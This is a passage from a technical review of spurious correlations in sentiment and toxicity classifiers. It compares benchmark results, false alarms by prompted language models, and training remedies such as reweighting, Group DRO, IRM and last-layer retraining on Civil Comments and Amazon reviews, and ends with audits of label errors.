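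Their film-review experiments suggest how much pretraining helps with new vocabulary. On the short reviews in SST2, an LSTM trained on SST2 got 87.5 percent right, while one trained on the longer IMDB reviews got 63.7 percent. For RoBERTa, the two scores were 95.6 and 91.0 percent. Pretraining had presumably taught RoBERTa many words that the IMDB reviews didn't contain. A larger model alone wasn't enough, since bigger versions of BERT lost about as much accuracy on new text as smaller ones.

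### From product reviews to tweets

BOSS, a benchmark for language models on unfamiliar text, includes both Amazon reviews and Civil Comments. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, trained a model on one "home" dataset for each task and tested it on others without further training. For sentiment, the home dataset was a set of Amazon reviews from 29 product categories, labelled positive, neutral or negative. They fine-tuned T5, a language model from Google, and tried it on seven datasets:

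| Test set | Text | Labels | Average length | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSC | Product reviews | 2 | 130 words | 95.6 |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2 | 229 words | 92.7 |
| Amazon (home) | Product reviews | 3 | 55 words | 90.9 |
| Yelp | Reviews of businesses | 3 | 132 words | 89.3 |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 3 | 19 words | 75.2 |
| SemEval | Tweets | 3 | 20 words | 49.9 |
| DynaSent | Sentences chosen or written to be hard for models | 3 | 14 words | 47.4 |

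Yuan and colleagues kept only the last three datasets for the benchmark, partly because the model did so badly on them. BOSS is therefore good for finding weaknesses, but its drops of 16 to 44 points overstate the usual drop when a sentiment classifier moves to new text. The Amazon model did better on IMDB than on Amazon reviews, although films are only a small part of what Amazon sells.

Film vocabulary can't be the main reason for the low score on SST, since the model handled IMDB well. SST sentences are much shorter, so the model has less evidence to outweigh a misleading word. Shortcuts could therefore cause more errors on SST, but so could ordinary ambiguity.

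The meaning of "neutral" may also have changed. A neutral product review presumably has three stars and mixes praise with criticism, while a neutral tweet may only announce when a concert starts. A model that had learned to identify neutral reviews by their mixed opinions would have no basis for labeling such a tweet neutral, so its accuracy would fall even though it had learned nothing false about product reviews.

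### Toxicity and the share of toxic texts

Yuan and colleagues trained the toxicity model on Civil Comments and tested it on three other datasets. Implicit Hate contains tweets, many of them hostile without using obvious insults. ToxiGen contains sentences that GPT-3, an early large language model, wrote about 13 minority groups. Yuan and colleagues made the third, AdvCivil, by having a program alter comments from Civil Comments until a classifier got them wrong.

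Accuracy fell from almost 90 percent to between 50 and 69 percent, but a large part of this fall may come from the share of toxic texts in each dataset. Two other models that Yuan and colleagues tested seem to have given nearly every text the same label. One got 10.6 percent right on Civil Comments and 80.9 percent on AdvCivil. The other got 89.7 and 20.2 percent. On each of the four datasets their scores add up to between 100 and 104 percent, as they would if one model nearly always answered "toxic" and the other "non-toxic". On that assumption, we can estimate how many texts in each set are toxic:

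| Test set | Estimated toxic share | Accuracy of always answering "non-toxic" | Fine-tuned T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (home) | 10% | 90% | 87.2 or 88.6% |
| AdvCivil | 80% | 20% | 57.5 or 50.7% |
| Implicit Hate | 37% | 63% | 63.8 or 62.3% |
| ToxiGen | 42% | 58% | 68.8 or 65.7% |

Yuan and colleagues publish two sets of scores for the fine-tuned model. On both Implicit Hate and Civil Comments, where it was trained, the model was no more accurate than a program that never flags anything. Its ability to tell toxic text from harmless text may have fallen much less than its accuracy. AUC would be a clearer measure of that ability.

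Civil Comments and Implicit Hate also define their labels differently. Civil Comments raters judged whether a comment was rude enough to make someone leave the conversation. Calling the mayor a moron meets that standard but isn't hate speech. A calm claim that some group is less intelligent is hateful, even though it isn't rude in the ordinary sense. A classifier that applied the Civil Comments definition perfectly would therefore still make mistakes on Implicit Hate.

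### Does accuracy at home predict accuracy elsewhere?

Yuan and colleagues varied model size, training length, the amount of training data and the number of trainable parameters, then compared accuracy on test data from the training source with accuracy on data from other sources. For all the sentiment sets and most of the toxicity sets, models that were more accurate on the training source were also more accurate on other sources. Accuracy on other sources rose less, so the gap widened as the models improved.

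AdvCivil was the exception, because models that did better on Civil Comments did worse on its altered comments. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models gained accuracy on Civil Comments by relying more on spurious correlations, which the alterations removed.

A simpler explanation could be that the two datasets contain different shares of toxic texts. A model that labels every comment toxic gets about 10 percent right on Civil Comments and 80 percent on AdvCivil. If it shifts towards labelling every comment non-toxic, the first score rises to 90 percent and the second falls to 20, which is roughly the range in Yuan and colleagues' plot. The two scores would move in opposite directions even if no model used a spurious word. Testing on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments from each set would distinguish between the two explanations.

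### Prompted language models in 2023

A developer can also classify texts by *prompting* a large language model, which means giving it written instructions instead of training it on labelled examples. Such a model hasn't been fitted to one dataset's labels, so it has had less chance to learn that dataset's spurious correlations. Yuan and colleagues tried this in 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, first with instructions alone and then with a few labelled examples from the home dataset added to the prompt.

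| Test set | Fine-tuned T5 (%) | GPT-3.5 Turbo, instructions only (%) | GPT-3.5 Turbo, with examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (home) | 90.9 | 85.6 | 87.8 |
| DynaSent | 47.4 | 74.5 | 77.2 |
| SemEval | 49.9 | 68.3 | 65.3 |
| SST | 75.2 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| Civil Comments (home) | 88.6 | 76.1 | 60.2 |
| AdvCivil | 50.7 | 80.6 | 80.6 |
| Implicit Hate | 62.3 | 52.7 | 54.7 |
| ToxiGen | 65.7 | 72.8 | 76.1 |

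On both tasks, the fine-tuned T5 did better than GPT-3.5 on test data from the same source as its training data, and GPT-3.5 did better on most of the other sets. The DynaSent result is the most useful for finding the cause of a drop in performance. GPT-3.5 classified about three-quarters of the DynaSent sentences correctly, so bad labels and hopelessly ambiguous sentences can't explain most of T5's errors there. T5 had learned something from Amazon reviews that didn't carry over. The two models scored about the same on SST, which suggests that its sentences are hard or their labels debatable.

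GPT-3.5's toxicity scores are consistent with it flagging too many texts as toxic. It did well on AdvCivil, where most texts are toxic, and poorly on Civil Comments, where few are. With examples in the prompt, it misclassified 40 of every 100 Civil Comments. If about 10 of those 100 are toxic, at least roughly 30 of the mistakes were false alarms.

Yuan and colleagues warn that large models' pretraining data may include the public test sets, and that their scores may partly reflect memorisation. The altered comments in AdvCivil were new in 2023, so GPT-3.5 can't have memorised them, though its training data may include the originals. GPT-3.5's score on ToxiGen may also be inflated, because the model's predecessor generated the test sentences.

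These Amazon scores are for models from 2023 or earlier, so they don't show how well a 2026 model would rate the same reviews, or whether it would still score lower than a small fine-tuned one.

### False alarms by models from 2023 and 2024

Two years later, *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) found that small fine-tuned models, BERT and RoBERTa, still did slightly better on toxicity than several prompted models, including GPT-4o. But it measured only each model's overall performance, not which words caused its errors.

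Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, studied cases where language models call harmless comments toxic. They took 30,000 Civil Comments that people had judged harmless and used GPT-4o-mini to identify those with an offensive word, about 1,400 in all. They then asked eleven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whether each comment was toxic. Every model wrongly flagged a larger share of the comments with offensive words than of those without. Larger models raised fewer false alarms than smaller ones from the same group, and commercial models raised fewer than open ones.

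In a closer look at GPT-4o, roughly half of the false alarms were on comments without offensive words. If that proportion also holds for the Civil Comments sample, where comments without offensive words were about 21 times as common as comments with them, an offensive word made a false alarm about 21 times as likely. But a site that made an exception for harmless uses of offensive words such as "damn" would still have about half of the false alarms.

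To see what else might be involved, Wang and colleagues gave three of the models short comments without offensive words and asked who had probably written each one and in what situation. The situations the models invented leaned towards debate, conspiracy and politics more often when the model had wrongly flagged the comment than when it had correctly let it pass. GPT-4 Turbo wrongly flagged fewer comments than the other two, but its situations leaned more strongly towards these topics.

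An invented situation may have little to do with why the model flagged the comment, so Wang and colleagues also put phrases about a topic in front of the comments. The rate of false alarms changed, which is better evidence that the topic affects the decision. This resembles the shortcut in which the word "movie" lowers the predicted sentiment of a review, except that it involves a whole topic instead of one word.

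In the same test, race came up slightly less in the invented situations than in the comments. This doesn't rule out bias against racial terms in the models, because the measure subtracts how strongly the original comment relates to a topic. If a comment already mentions Black people, the invented situation can't score much higher on race.

### The word "you" in 2026

Much newer models still flag many comments in Civil Comments that most raters did not consider toxic. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, gave 1.25 million of the comments to Claude Haiku 5.5, with the question and definitions that the original raters had used. Haiku labeled 22 percent of them toxic, compared with 7.6 percent by the raters' majority vote, so at most about a third of its flags could match the majority label. Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 27 percent of the comments in a 5 percent sample.

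Haiku's false alarms were more common in comments that repeated the word "you", although it may simply have used a stricter definition of toxicity than the crowd, which would not be a shortcut. Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12 percent of those without the word and 51 percent of those that used it four or more times. For a single human rater, the figures were 6 and 10 percent.

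To separate strictness from reliance on "you", Yue and Vance had Haiku and Sonnet rate comments from 0 to 100, then flagged the highest-scoring comments, up to the number the crowd had flagged. They applied the same limit to five open models, including Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B. All seven models still flagged harmless comments with four or more "you" words 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as harmless comments with none, so strictness alone doesn't explain the pattern.

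The other test was to edit the comments. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Neither sentence is abusive, so this counterfactual edit should not have changed the label.

The effect is large enough to mislead a researcher. Replies deeper in a thread address other people more often. Toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply according to Haiku's labels, but fell by 0.12 points according to the crowd's. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed two-thirds of the false rise, while showing Haiku the comment being answered made the rise steeper.

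"You" is harder to dismiss as irrelevant than "movie", because it can make an insult worse. "You are an idiot" is more likely to drive someone out of a conversation than "they are idiots". Like "not", the word matters in combination with other words. Haiku wrongly counts it as evidence of toxicity even when there is no insult.

Frequent use of "you" was also one of the ten patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava found in BERT and RoBERTa after training on Civil Comments. The prompted models were not trained on that dataset for this task, so they may have learned the pattern from text in general or from the training companies use to make models avoid abuse. They may have seen Civil Comments during pretraining, since the dataset has been public for years. But if Haiku memorised the labels, it still predicted them poorly.

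However, fine-tuning can also teach a large model spurious correlations in its new data, as the LoRA experiments with inserted dates showed. Prompting avoids that risk but leaves the model's existing associations in place, and a site owner can't remove them by correcting a training set.

### Harmless identity mentions and commercial services

The results for Haiku and Sonnet do not show whether current models also flag too many harmless comments about Muslims or gay people. Some older results look encouraging. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, correctly classified 98.7 percent of the English sentences in HateCheck, a test set of short hateful and harmless sentences.

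But this score covers all the sentences together, so the mistakes could be concentrated in harmless sentences that name a group. HateCheck has been public since 2021, and GPT-4o-mini may have been trained on it. As with Perspective, good results on short test sentences may not carry over to real news comments.

Many sites buy a ready-made moderation service instead of building a classifier. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five of them and reports that services removed too much in some cases and too little in others. It also cites earlier work in which Perspective systematically flagged too much text by or about LGBTQ communities, and too much *counter-speech*, meaning replies that argue against hate. Counter-speech often has to name the group it defends and may quote the insult, so a classifier that relies on those words will tend to flag it.

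According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw won't help users move to another service. As of October 2026, existing users can still send it comments, but new sites can't sign up because it stopped handling access requests in February.

The closure also affects research, because many studies of online abuse used Perspective's scores to measure toxicity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses what its loss means for that work. Yue and Vance expect large language models to replace Perspective, in which case the reliance on "you" would carry over into the measurements. Researchers have until the end of the year to check whether Perspective still gives harmless comments about gay people higher scores than abuse aimed at others.

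## Trials of training methods meant to remove the reliance

In the main comparison, several alternatives to standard training raise worst-group accuracy on Civil Comments by about 10 to 14 points. But giving toxic comments more weight achieves nearly all of that gain without using any information about identity.

### Giving some comments more weight

The simplest remedy is to *reweight by class*, so that toxic and non-toxic comments have the same total weight. With n_y for the number of training comments that have label y, training minimises

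½ Σ_y (1/n_y) Σ_{i: y_i = y} ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

Weighting comments so that the toxic and non-toxic classes count equally requires only the toxicity labels. In the CivilComments-WILDS training set, each toxic comment then counts as much as 7.8 non-toxic ones. Like discarding non-toxic comments, this weighting leaves the link between identity and toxicity as strong as before.

*Reweighting by group* applies the same formula to groups instead of labels. The four groups could be toxic and non-toxic comments with and without a mention of Black people. Giving the groups equal weight removes the link between that mention and toxicity, but someone first has to mark whether each training comment mentions the identity.

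*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO) also needs a group for every training comment, but it adjusts the weights as training goes on. It tries to make the largest group loss as small as possible:

min_θ max_g L_g(θ)

θ is the model's parameters, and L_g is the average loss on group g. Training starts with equal group weights. Each step multiplies every weight by exp(η L_g), where η is a small constant, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and updates the model on the weighted loss. With η = 1 and two groups whose losses are 0.2 and 0.9, one step moves the weights from 50 percent each to 33 and 67 percent. The harder group keeps gaining weight until the model improves on it.

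*Just Train Twice*, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, does without identity annotations during training:

1. Train an ordinary model for a short time.
2. List the training comments that it gets wrong.
3. Train a second model from the start, with each listed comment counting several times.

The method relies on the first model following the shortcut, so that its mistakes are the comments where the shortcut fails. But on Civil Comments, many of the mistakes are missed toxicity. For example, if the first model is 92.2 percent accurate on 1,000 comments, 114 of them toxic, and misses 40 percent of the toxic ones, it makes 78 mistakes, of which 46 are missed toxic comments and 32 are false alarms. If each mistake then counts six times, the total weight of non-toxic comments falls from 7.8 times that of toxic comments to about 3 times, so the method unintentionally balances the classes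 part of the way.

### Looking for a rule that holds everywhere

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) needs training data from at least two sources, or *environments*, in which the spurious cue is reliable to different degrees. The researcher must know which environment each text comes from, but doesn't have to name the cue. In its usual practical form, training minimises

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ (dR_e(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

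R_e is the average loss in environment e, Φ is the model's score for a text, and w multiplies every score. The second term penalises the model if making all the scores slightly larger would lower the loss in one environment. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty.

In the logistic model used earlier, the cue's best weight was about 0.7 when the cue was right 80 percent of the time and about 1.1 when it was right 90 percent of the time, so no single weight would be best in both environments. A word like "idiot" would have the same best weight in both if it predicted toxicity equally well in each.

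*Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (Shi, Seely and colleagues, 2021) pursues the same goal by rewarding the model when the gradients from different environments point the same way, so that a step that helps in one also helps in the others. In a small artificial example, one feature predicts the label correctly 93 percent of the time in every environment, while others are more accurate in training but fail elsewhere. Standard training reached 97 percent accuracy on the training data and 57 percent on the test data, while gradient matching reached 93 percent on both. Its training accuracy was lower because it did not rely on the misleading features, which help on the training data.

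### Refitting only the last layer

Last-layer retraining starts from the assumption that an ordinary model has learned both the genuine and the spurious features, and that the mistake lies mostly in how the final layer weighs them. It has three steps:

1. Train the whole model in the standard way.
2. Freeze everything except the final layer.
3. Discard the final layer and fit a new one on *held-out* comments, which the first step did not use.

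In the original version, deep feature reweighting (DFR), the held-out comments include equal numbers from every group, so only these comments need identity annotations. Researchers often draw these comments from half of the validation set. In CivilComments-WILDS, that half has only about 1,050 toxic comments without an identity mention, so a balanced set of four groups has about 4,200 comments, less than 2 percent of the size of the training set.

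### Scores on Civil Comments

Koh and colleagues used DistilBERT and the sixteen groups to compare several of these methods, along with CORAL, which penalises differences between groups in the average and spread of the model's internal features. LaBonte and colleagues used BERT and the four-group version, and they note that Kirichenko and colleagues did the same in their work on last-layer retraining.

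| Groups in the score | Method | Groups used in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen | Standard training | None | 92.2 | 56.0 ± 3.6 | Koh and colleagues |
| Sixteen | Reweighting | Label | 89.8 | 69.2 ± 0.9 | Koh and colleagues |
| Sixteen | Group DRO | Label | 90.2 | 69.1 ± 1.8 | Koh and colleagues |
| Sixteen | Reweighting | Label and Black | 89.2 | 66.2 ± 1.2 | Koh and colleagues |
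| Sixteen | CORAL | Label and Black | 88.7 | 65.6 ± 1.3 | Koh and colleagues |
| Sixteen | IRM | Label and Black | 88.8 | 66.3 ± 2.1 | Koh and colleagues |
| Sixteen | Group DRO | Label and Black | 89.9 | 70.0 ± 2.0 | Koh and colleagues |
| Four | Last-layer retraining (DFR) | Label and any identity | – | 70.1 | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Four | Mixture of two balancing methods | Label | – | 77.6 | LaBonte and colleagues |

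The 77.6 percent at the bottom and Group DRO's 70.0 percent were measured on different groups, which by the earlier estimate could account for almost 6 of the 7.6 points between them. The same problem affects the earlier comparison between the UNMASK repair (71.8 percent on sixteen groups) and Kirichenko and colleagues' 70.1 percent.

### How much of the gain is class balance

Reweighting by label alone raises worst-group accuracy by 13.2 points, and the best method in Koh and colleagues' comparison raises it by 14.0. The 0.8-point difference could easily be due to chance, since its standard error over five runs is about 1 point.

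Reweighting by mentions of Black people as well as by label lowered the score from 69.2 to 66.2 percent. If reliance on identity terms were the main cause of the low score, the added weighting should have raised it. Koh and colleagues chose this identity because, of the eight groups of harmless comments, those about Black people had the lowest accuracy. Accuracy on comments about Black people improved slightly, but it fell on some other groups, such as harmless comments about LGBTQ people.

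The group sizes suggest why. Fewer than 4 percent of training comments mention Black people, but these comments make up half of what the model trains on when the four groups have equal weight. If the training set has the same proportions as the test set, it contains about 3,100 toxic comments that mention Black people. When only the labels have equal weight, each toxic comment would come up 4.4 times in one pass through the data. With four equal groups, each toxic comment that mentions Black people would come up about 22 times, and each of the others 2.5 times. The model therefore trains less on abuse of Christians or Muslims and has more chance to memorise a few thousand comments.

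The scores for IRM and CORAL are even less informative about those methods. Koh and colleagues built both on top of the reweighted version, and both scored within a point of it. The penalty that worked best was the smallest they tried, so IRM's 10-point gain over standard training comes from reweighting. A version of Group DRO with 512 groups, one for each combination of label and the eight identities, did about as well as the other Group DRO models.

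Idrissi and colleagues had argued for simple balancing more generally in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2022). According to LaBonte and colleagues, the paper showed that equal class sizes greatly improve worst-group accuracy on some datasets without group annotations. But it relied on an extensive search for training settings and used group labels to choose among them, so a developer without such labels might not find the same settings.

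The four-group counts also show why balancing the classes helps so much on this dataset. Among non-toxic training comments, 61 mention an identity for every 100 that don't. Among toxic comments, 72 don't mention one for every 100 that do. Giving the two classes equal weight therefore makes the four groups fairly close in size. The celebrity photographs mentioned earlier include only 6 blond men for every 100 blond women, and balancing hair colour can't change that. Civil Comments is a poor dataset for testing whether a method can cope with a very rare group, at least when researchers merge all the identities.

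### Three ways to balance two classes

LaBonte and colleagues found that it matters a good deal *how* one balances the classes. They compared three common ways:

- *Subsetting* throws away non-toxic comments at random until the two classes are equally large, and keeps the same selection throughout training.
- *Upsampling* keeps all the comments but draws toxic ones more often, so that each batch is about half toxic.
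- *Upweighting* also keeps all the comments and multiplies the loss on each toxic one by the ratio of the class sizes.

Upsampling and upweighting push the model in the same direction on average. With both methods, worst-group accuracy on Civil Comments fell sharply during long training and ended no better than with unbalanced classes. Subsetting avoided this drop. The celebrity photographs, which also have very unequal classes, showed the same pattern.

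LaBonte and colleagues think the cause is overfitting to the smaller group within the smaller class, which here means toxic comments without an identity mention. They trained for 20 passes through the data, without stopping early. The class sizes show how much repetition this involves, if each pass draws as many comments as the set holds:

| Method | Non-toxic comments kept | Uses of each toxic comment in 20 passes | Uses of each non-toxic comment |
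|---|---|---|---|
| Subsetting | 30,515 | 20 | 20 |
| Mixture (3:1) | 91,545 | 40 | 13 |
| Upsampling | 238,523 | 88 | 11 |
| Upweighting | 238,523 | 20, each with a weight of 7.8 | 20 |

A model trained on the same insulting comment 88 times can memorise it instead of learning what makes it abusive. The model then has little basis for recognising a new toxic comment that uses different words.

The table also explains why reweighting worked well for Koh and colleagues even though it is a form of upsampling. They trained for at most five passes and stopped early if the validation score got worse, so they used each toxic comment no more than about 22 times. LaBonte and colleagues agree that well-chosen early stopping seems to prevent the collapse.

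The *mixture* in the table combines the first two methods. It discards non-toxic comments until there are three for each toxic one, then draws toxic comments more often to balance the batches. The model gets three times as many non-toxic comments to learn from as with subsetting, and sees each toxic comment repeated less than half as often as with upsampling. The mixture had the highest worst-group accuracy of all the balancing methods on Civil Comments, averaging 77.6 percent over three runs.

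Subsetting can discard most of a small group within the larger class. On Waterbirds, only 184 landbirds appear over water, and cutting the landbirds down to the number of waterbirds leaves about 56 of those 184, which lowered worst-group accuracy. This is less of a danger on Civil Comments, where about 38 percent of non-toxic comments mention an identity, so about 11,600 of those comments would remain.

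The effect of model size depends on the balancing method. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned five versions of BERT, from 4.4 to 109 million parameters. With a suitable balancing method, larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, increasing the size made no difference to this accuracy or lowered it, and the worst cases were on Civil Comments. Sagawa and colleagues' finding that larger networks did worse on their smallest groups may therefore not apply to pretrained models with well-balanced classes.

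Some difference between groups remains even when the classes are balanced. Within each class, the model's internal features vary more widely for the smaller group than for the larger one. In all three runs on Civil Comments, the class with the larger difference in spread also had the larger gap in accuracy between groups. The wider spread could make the smaller group harder to separate from the other class, or it could be another result of having fewer examples.

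### Why last-layer retraining works

Earlier work had found that last-layer retraining helped even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why. They first suspected that training pulls the features of all comments with the same label towards an average dominated by the larger groups. Held-out comments would not be affected, so a layer fitted to them might be fairer. But the features did not cluster this way within the usual length of training.

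Their second, simpler explanation was that the held-out data had a better balance of groups after all. To test it, they varied the size of the smaller group in each class from 5 to 100 percent of the larger one, separately in the data for the first training and in the data for retraining the last layer. They kept the classes equal in size and the total amount of data constant. Retraining clearly improved on standard training only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and it did harm when they were worse balanced.

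On Civil Comments, a model with a retrained last layer did almost exactly as well as one trained from start to finish on data with the same balance. The correlation between the two worst-group accuracies was at least 0.995 at every ratio. This suggests that retraining the last layer has the same effect as training on better-balanced data, with less computation, and does nothing more to remove a shortcut.

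That also explains two versions of the method that don't use group annotations. One balances only the classes in the held-out set. The other, *automatic feature reweighting*, gives held-out comment i a weight proportional to

β exp(−γ p_i)

where p_i is the probability that the first model gave to the correct label, β evens out the classes, and γ controls how much mistakes count. With γ = 5, a comment whose correct label got a probability of 10 percent has about 55 times the weight of one that got 90 percent. With γ = 0, only the class balancing is left. Like Just Train Twice, this method treats the first model's mistakes as a stand-in for the small groups, and it will also give extra weight to comments with wrong labels.

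Retraining the last layer can also repair a model damaged by upsampling or upweighting. When either method had ruined the full model's worst-group accuracy, fitting a new last layer on class-balanced data restored it to about the level of the best balancing method. In two cases on Civil Comments, retraining the last layer beat every fully trained model by at least one standard deviation. The features must therefore have remained useful even when worst-group accuracy collapsed, as they did in the experiments with planted words. Hill and colleagues also found that explicitly balancing groups worked better than balancing classes across their datasets, so identity annotations have some value even if they account for the smaller part of the gain.

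### Invariant training with a reversed link

Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, tested IRM on Civil Comments, selecting comments so that half of each environment was toxic and half mentioned a particular identity. This selection rules out class imbalance as the explanation. The mention matched the toxic label 80 and 90 percent of the time in the two training environments, but the link was reversed in the test environment, where they matched only 10 percent of the time.

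They turned each comment into a list of numbers with a pretrained language model and trained only a logistic regression on those numbers. They expected such a simple model to be especially prone to using the cue. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs.

| Identity | Standard, same link | IRM, same link | Standard, reversed link | IRM, reversed link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3 | 80.6 | 48.2 | 58.1 |
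| Muslim | 84.7 | 81.1 | 48.6 | 57.0 |
| LGBTQ | 84.4 | 78.7 | 55.7 | 60.5 |
| Psychiatric illness or learning disability | 83.0 | 80.3 | 63.0 | 62.5 |

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) did 5 to 10 points better on the reversed test for three of the four identities. The difference in error rates between comments that mention Black people and other comments, averaged over false alarms and missed toxicity, fell from about 50 to 30 points.

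To estimate how well a classifier could do if it ignored identity completely, Adragna and colleagues trained the same kind of model on about 26,000 comments that mention no identity, half of them toxic and half harmless. They could not simply delete the identity from a comment, since it can run through the whole text. The model got 80.3 percent right, which they take as a rough upper limit. By that standard, IRM closed between a fifth and a third of the gap for the three identities where it helped. An accuracy of 58 percent is not a good result, since labeling every comment toxic would get 50 percent.

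The drop in accuracy between the two tests also shows that IRM only partly removed the reliance. For Black identity, IRM's accuracy fell from 80.6 percent on the test with the same link as in training to 58.1 percent on the test with the link reversed. A classifier that did not use the mention should do about equally well on both.

Adragna and colleagues also tested the reliance more directly by adding a marker to the input indicating whether the comment mentioned the identity. If a model uses identity, making it easier to detect should lower accuracy more when the link between identity and toxicity is reversed. Accuracy fell by 8 to 16 points with standard training, but with IRM it fell by only 2 points for the first three identities and 6 for the fourth. This is good evidence that IRM reduced the use of identity. Few other trials of remedies include a similar test.

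It is less clear what IRM used instead. Adragna and colleagues suspected comment length, and tested this by representing each comment as either the sum or the average of its word vectors. Longer comments tend to have larger sums, while averaging removes the information about length. On the reversed test, IRM's accuracy was 62.3 percent with sums and 50 percent with averages. With averages, its accuracy was also only 50 percent when the training link still held, so it had apparently found no stable feature to use.

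Length may be the reason, but averaging also makes all the numbers much smaller, so the explicit identity marker included in these inputs stands out more. That could explain why standard training with averages got only 12 percent right on the reversed test, close to the 10 percent a model would get from identity alone. Averaged word vectors probably also hold some stable sign of abuse, since words like "idiot" affect the average too. If IRM did rely on length, it replaced one shortcut with another, which would probably fail on Twitter because tweets have a length limit, as Adragna and colleagues note.

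### How far to trust the scores

Researchers often chose the settings behind these scores using data that a developer wouldn't have. Adragna and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings each for standard training and IRM, then chose among them partly by accuracy on the reversed test. They limited the number of combinations in advance, but the scores are still optimistic. Koh and colleagues used a separate validation set with identity annotations to choose settings and decide when to stop, even for standard training.

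Small groups also make the validation score unreliable, since the validation set is only a third the size of the test set. Reweighting by label and Black identity scored higher than reweighting by label alone on the validation set (66.6 against 65.9 percent) but 3 points lower on the test set, so choosing between them by validation score would have meant picking the worse method.

LaBonte and colleagues also chose the proportions of their mixture by accuracy on the worse of the two classes, which needs no identity annotations, and arrived at the same 3:1 ratio on Civil Comments. They kept most other settings at standard values. This fits the view that the problem on this dataset is mainly class imbalance, because a measure of class accuracy was enough to solve it.

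Most of the trials also have few runs. Koh and colleagues used five, while LaBonte and colleagues and Hill and colleagues each used three. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two methods with three runs each has a standard error of 1.6 points. A gain of 13 points is much larger than that error, but a ranking of methods that score between 69 and 71 percent is unreliable.

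Label reweighting also lowered average accuracy from 92.2 to 89.8 percent, or 24 more mistakes per 1,000 comments. If the share of toxic comments caught rose from 60 to 75 percent, or by 17 comments per 1,000, false alarms would have to rise by 41 per 1,000. A site with too few moderators may not want that exchange, even though it is a clear success when measured by worst-group accuracy. Ravuru and Srivastava's product-of-experts method, by contrast, led to fewer false alarms but more missed abuse.

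Reweighting by label works much like lowering the cutoff for calling a comment toxic, so the natural comparison is an ordinary model with a lower cutoff. Koh and colleagues' table doesn't include one, though it would take almost no extra computation. The comparison would show whether any of the methods changes what the classifier has learned or mostly changes how readily it flags a comment. Testing how the classifier responds to edits of identity terms, before and after each method is applied, would help answer the same question.

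### Why Amazon has no matching trials

Amazon reviews have no comparable series of trials, mainly because researchers haven't agreed on how to divide the reviews into groups. Group DRO and DFR need those groups for training. Just Train Twice can train without them, but testing whether it worked would still require them. Amazon binary also already has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so balancing the classes, which helped most on Civil Comments, would change nothing.

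Koh and colleagues did run three of the methods on Amazon-WILDS, which divides reviews by customer. They measured accuracy for the customer at the 10th percentile:

| Method | Accuracy at the 10th percentile |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 53.8 |
| Group DRO | 53.3 |
| CORAL | 52.9 |
| IRM | 52.4 |

None of the methods improved on standard training. This is not surprising if the reviews that are hardest to classify come from customers whose star ratings don't match what they write. Group DRO would give these customers the most weight, but that wouldn't make their reviews more informative. The result doesn't show whether the methods could stop a classifier from relying on "movie", because grouping reviews by customer doesn't isolate that word.

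In the closest existing work, which used planted words, Chew and colleagues' NFL methods and last-layer retraining both recovered most of the lost accuracy on Amazon binary. Researchers could also test natural cues by taking suspected words such as "liberal" or "book", dividing the 400,000 test reviews by label and by whether they contain each word, and reporting the lowest accuracy among the groups. Common words would give groups of thousands of reviews, much larger than the 520 toxic comments about other religions in Civil Comments.

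## Audits of the labels

A classifier's measured accuracy depends on the labels it is checked against. If a customer praises a kettle in a review but gives it one star, a classifier that correctly labels the review positive is marked wrong. *Label noise* includes both labels that are plainly wrong, the main concern with star ratings, and labels that another set of raters would have assigned differently, the main concern with toxicity.

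### When the stars contradict the text

A star rating can contradict the review because the customer thought one star was the top mark or clicked on the wrong star. A customer who writes "wonderful book, arrived with a torn cover" may also give one star because of the delivery. With sarcasm, the label can be right but look wrong. "Just what I needed, another broken toaster" deserves its one star, but a program that counts words may classify it as positive and flag the label as an error. Programs can therefore flag labels that may be wrong, but people have to check them.

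Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, combined the two for ten well-known datasets. Their Amazon collection had no separate test set, so they examined all of it:

1. They removed the two-star and four-star reviews, which are easy to confuse with one-star and five-star reviews. This left 9,996,437 reviews with one, three or five stars.
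2. They trained a simple text classifier, fastText, by cross-validation, so that the prediction for each review came from a model that had not trained on it.
3. For each rating j, they set a threshold t_j, the average probability that the model gave to j among reviews to which customers had given that rating, rightly or wrongly. A review with a different rating counted as a probable j if its probability for j reached t_j.
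4. From these counts they estimated how many labels were wrong. They then flagged that number of reviews, 533,249, choosing those where the model most strongly preferred another rating to the one given.
5. They drew 1,000 of the flagged reviews at random and showed each one to five crowd workers, along with the given rating and the model's preferred rating.
6. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. This happened for 732 reviews.

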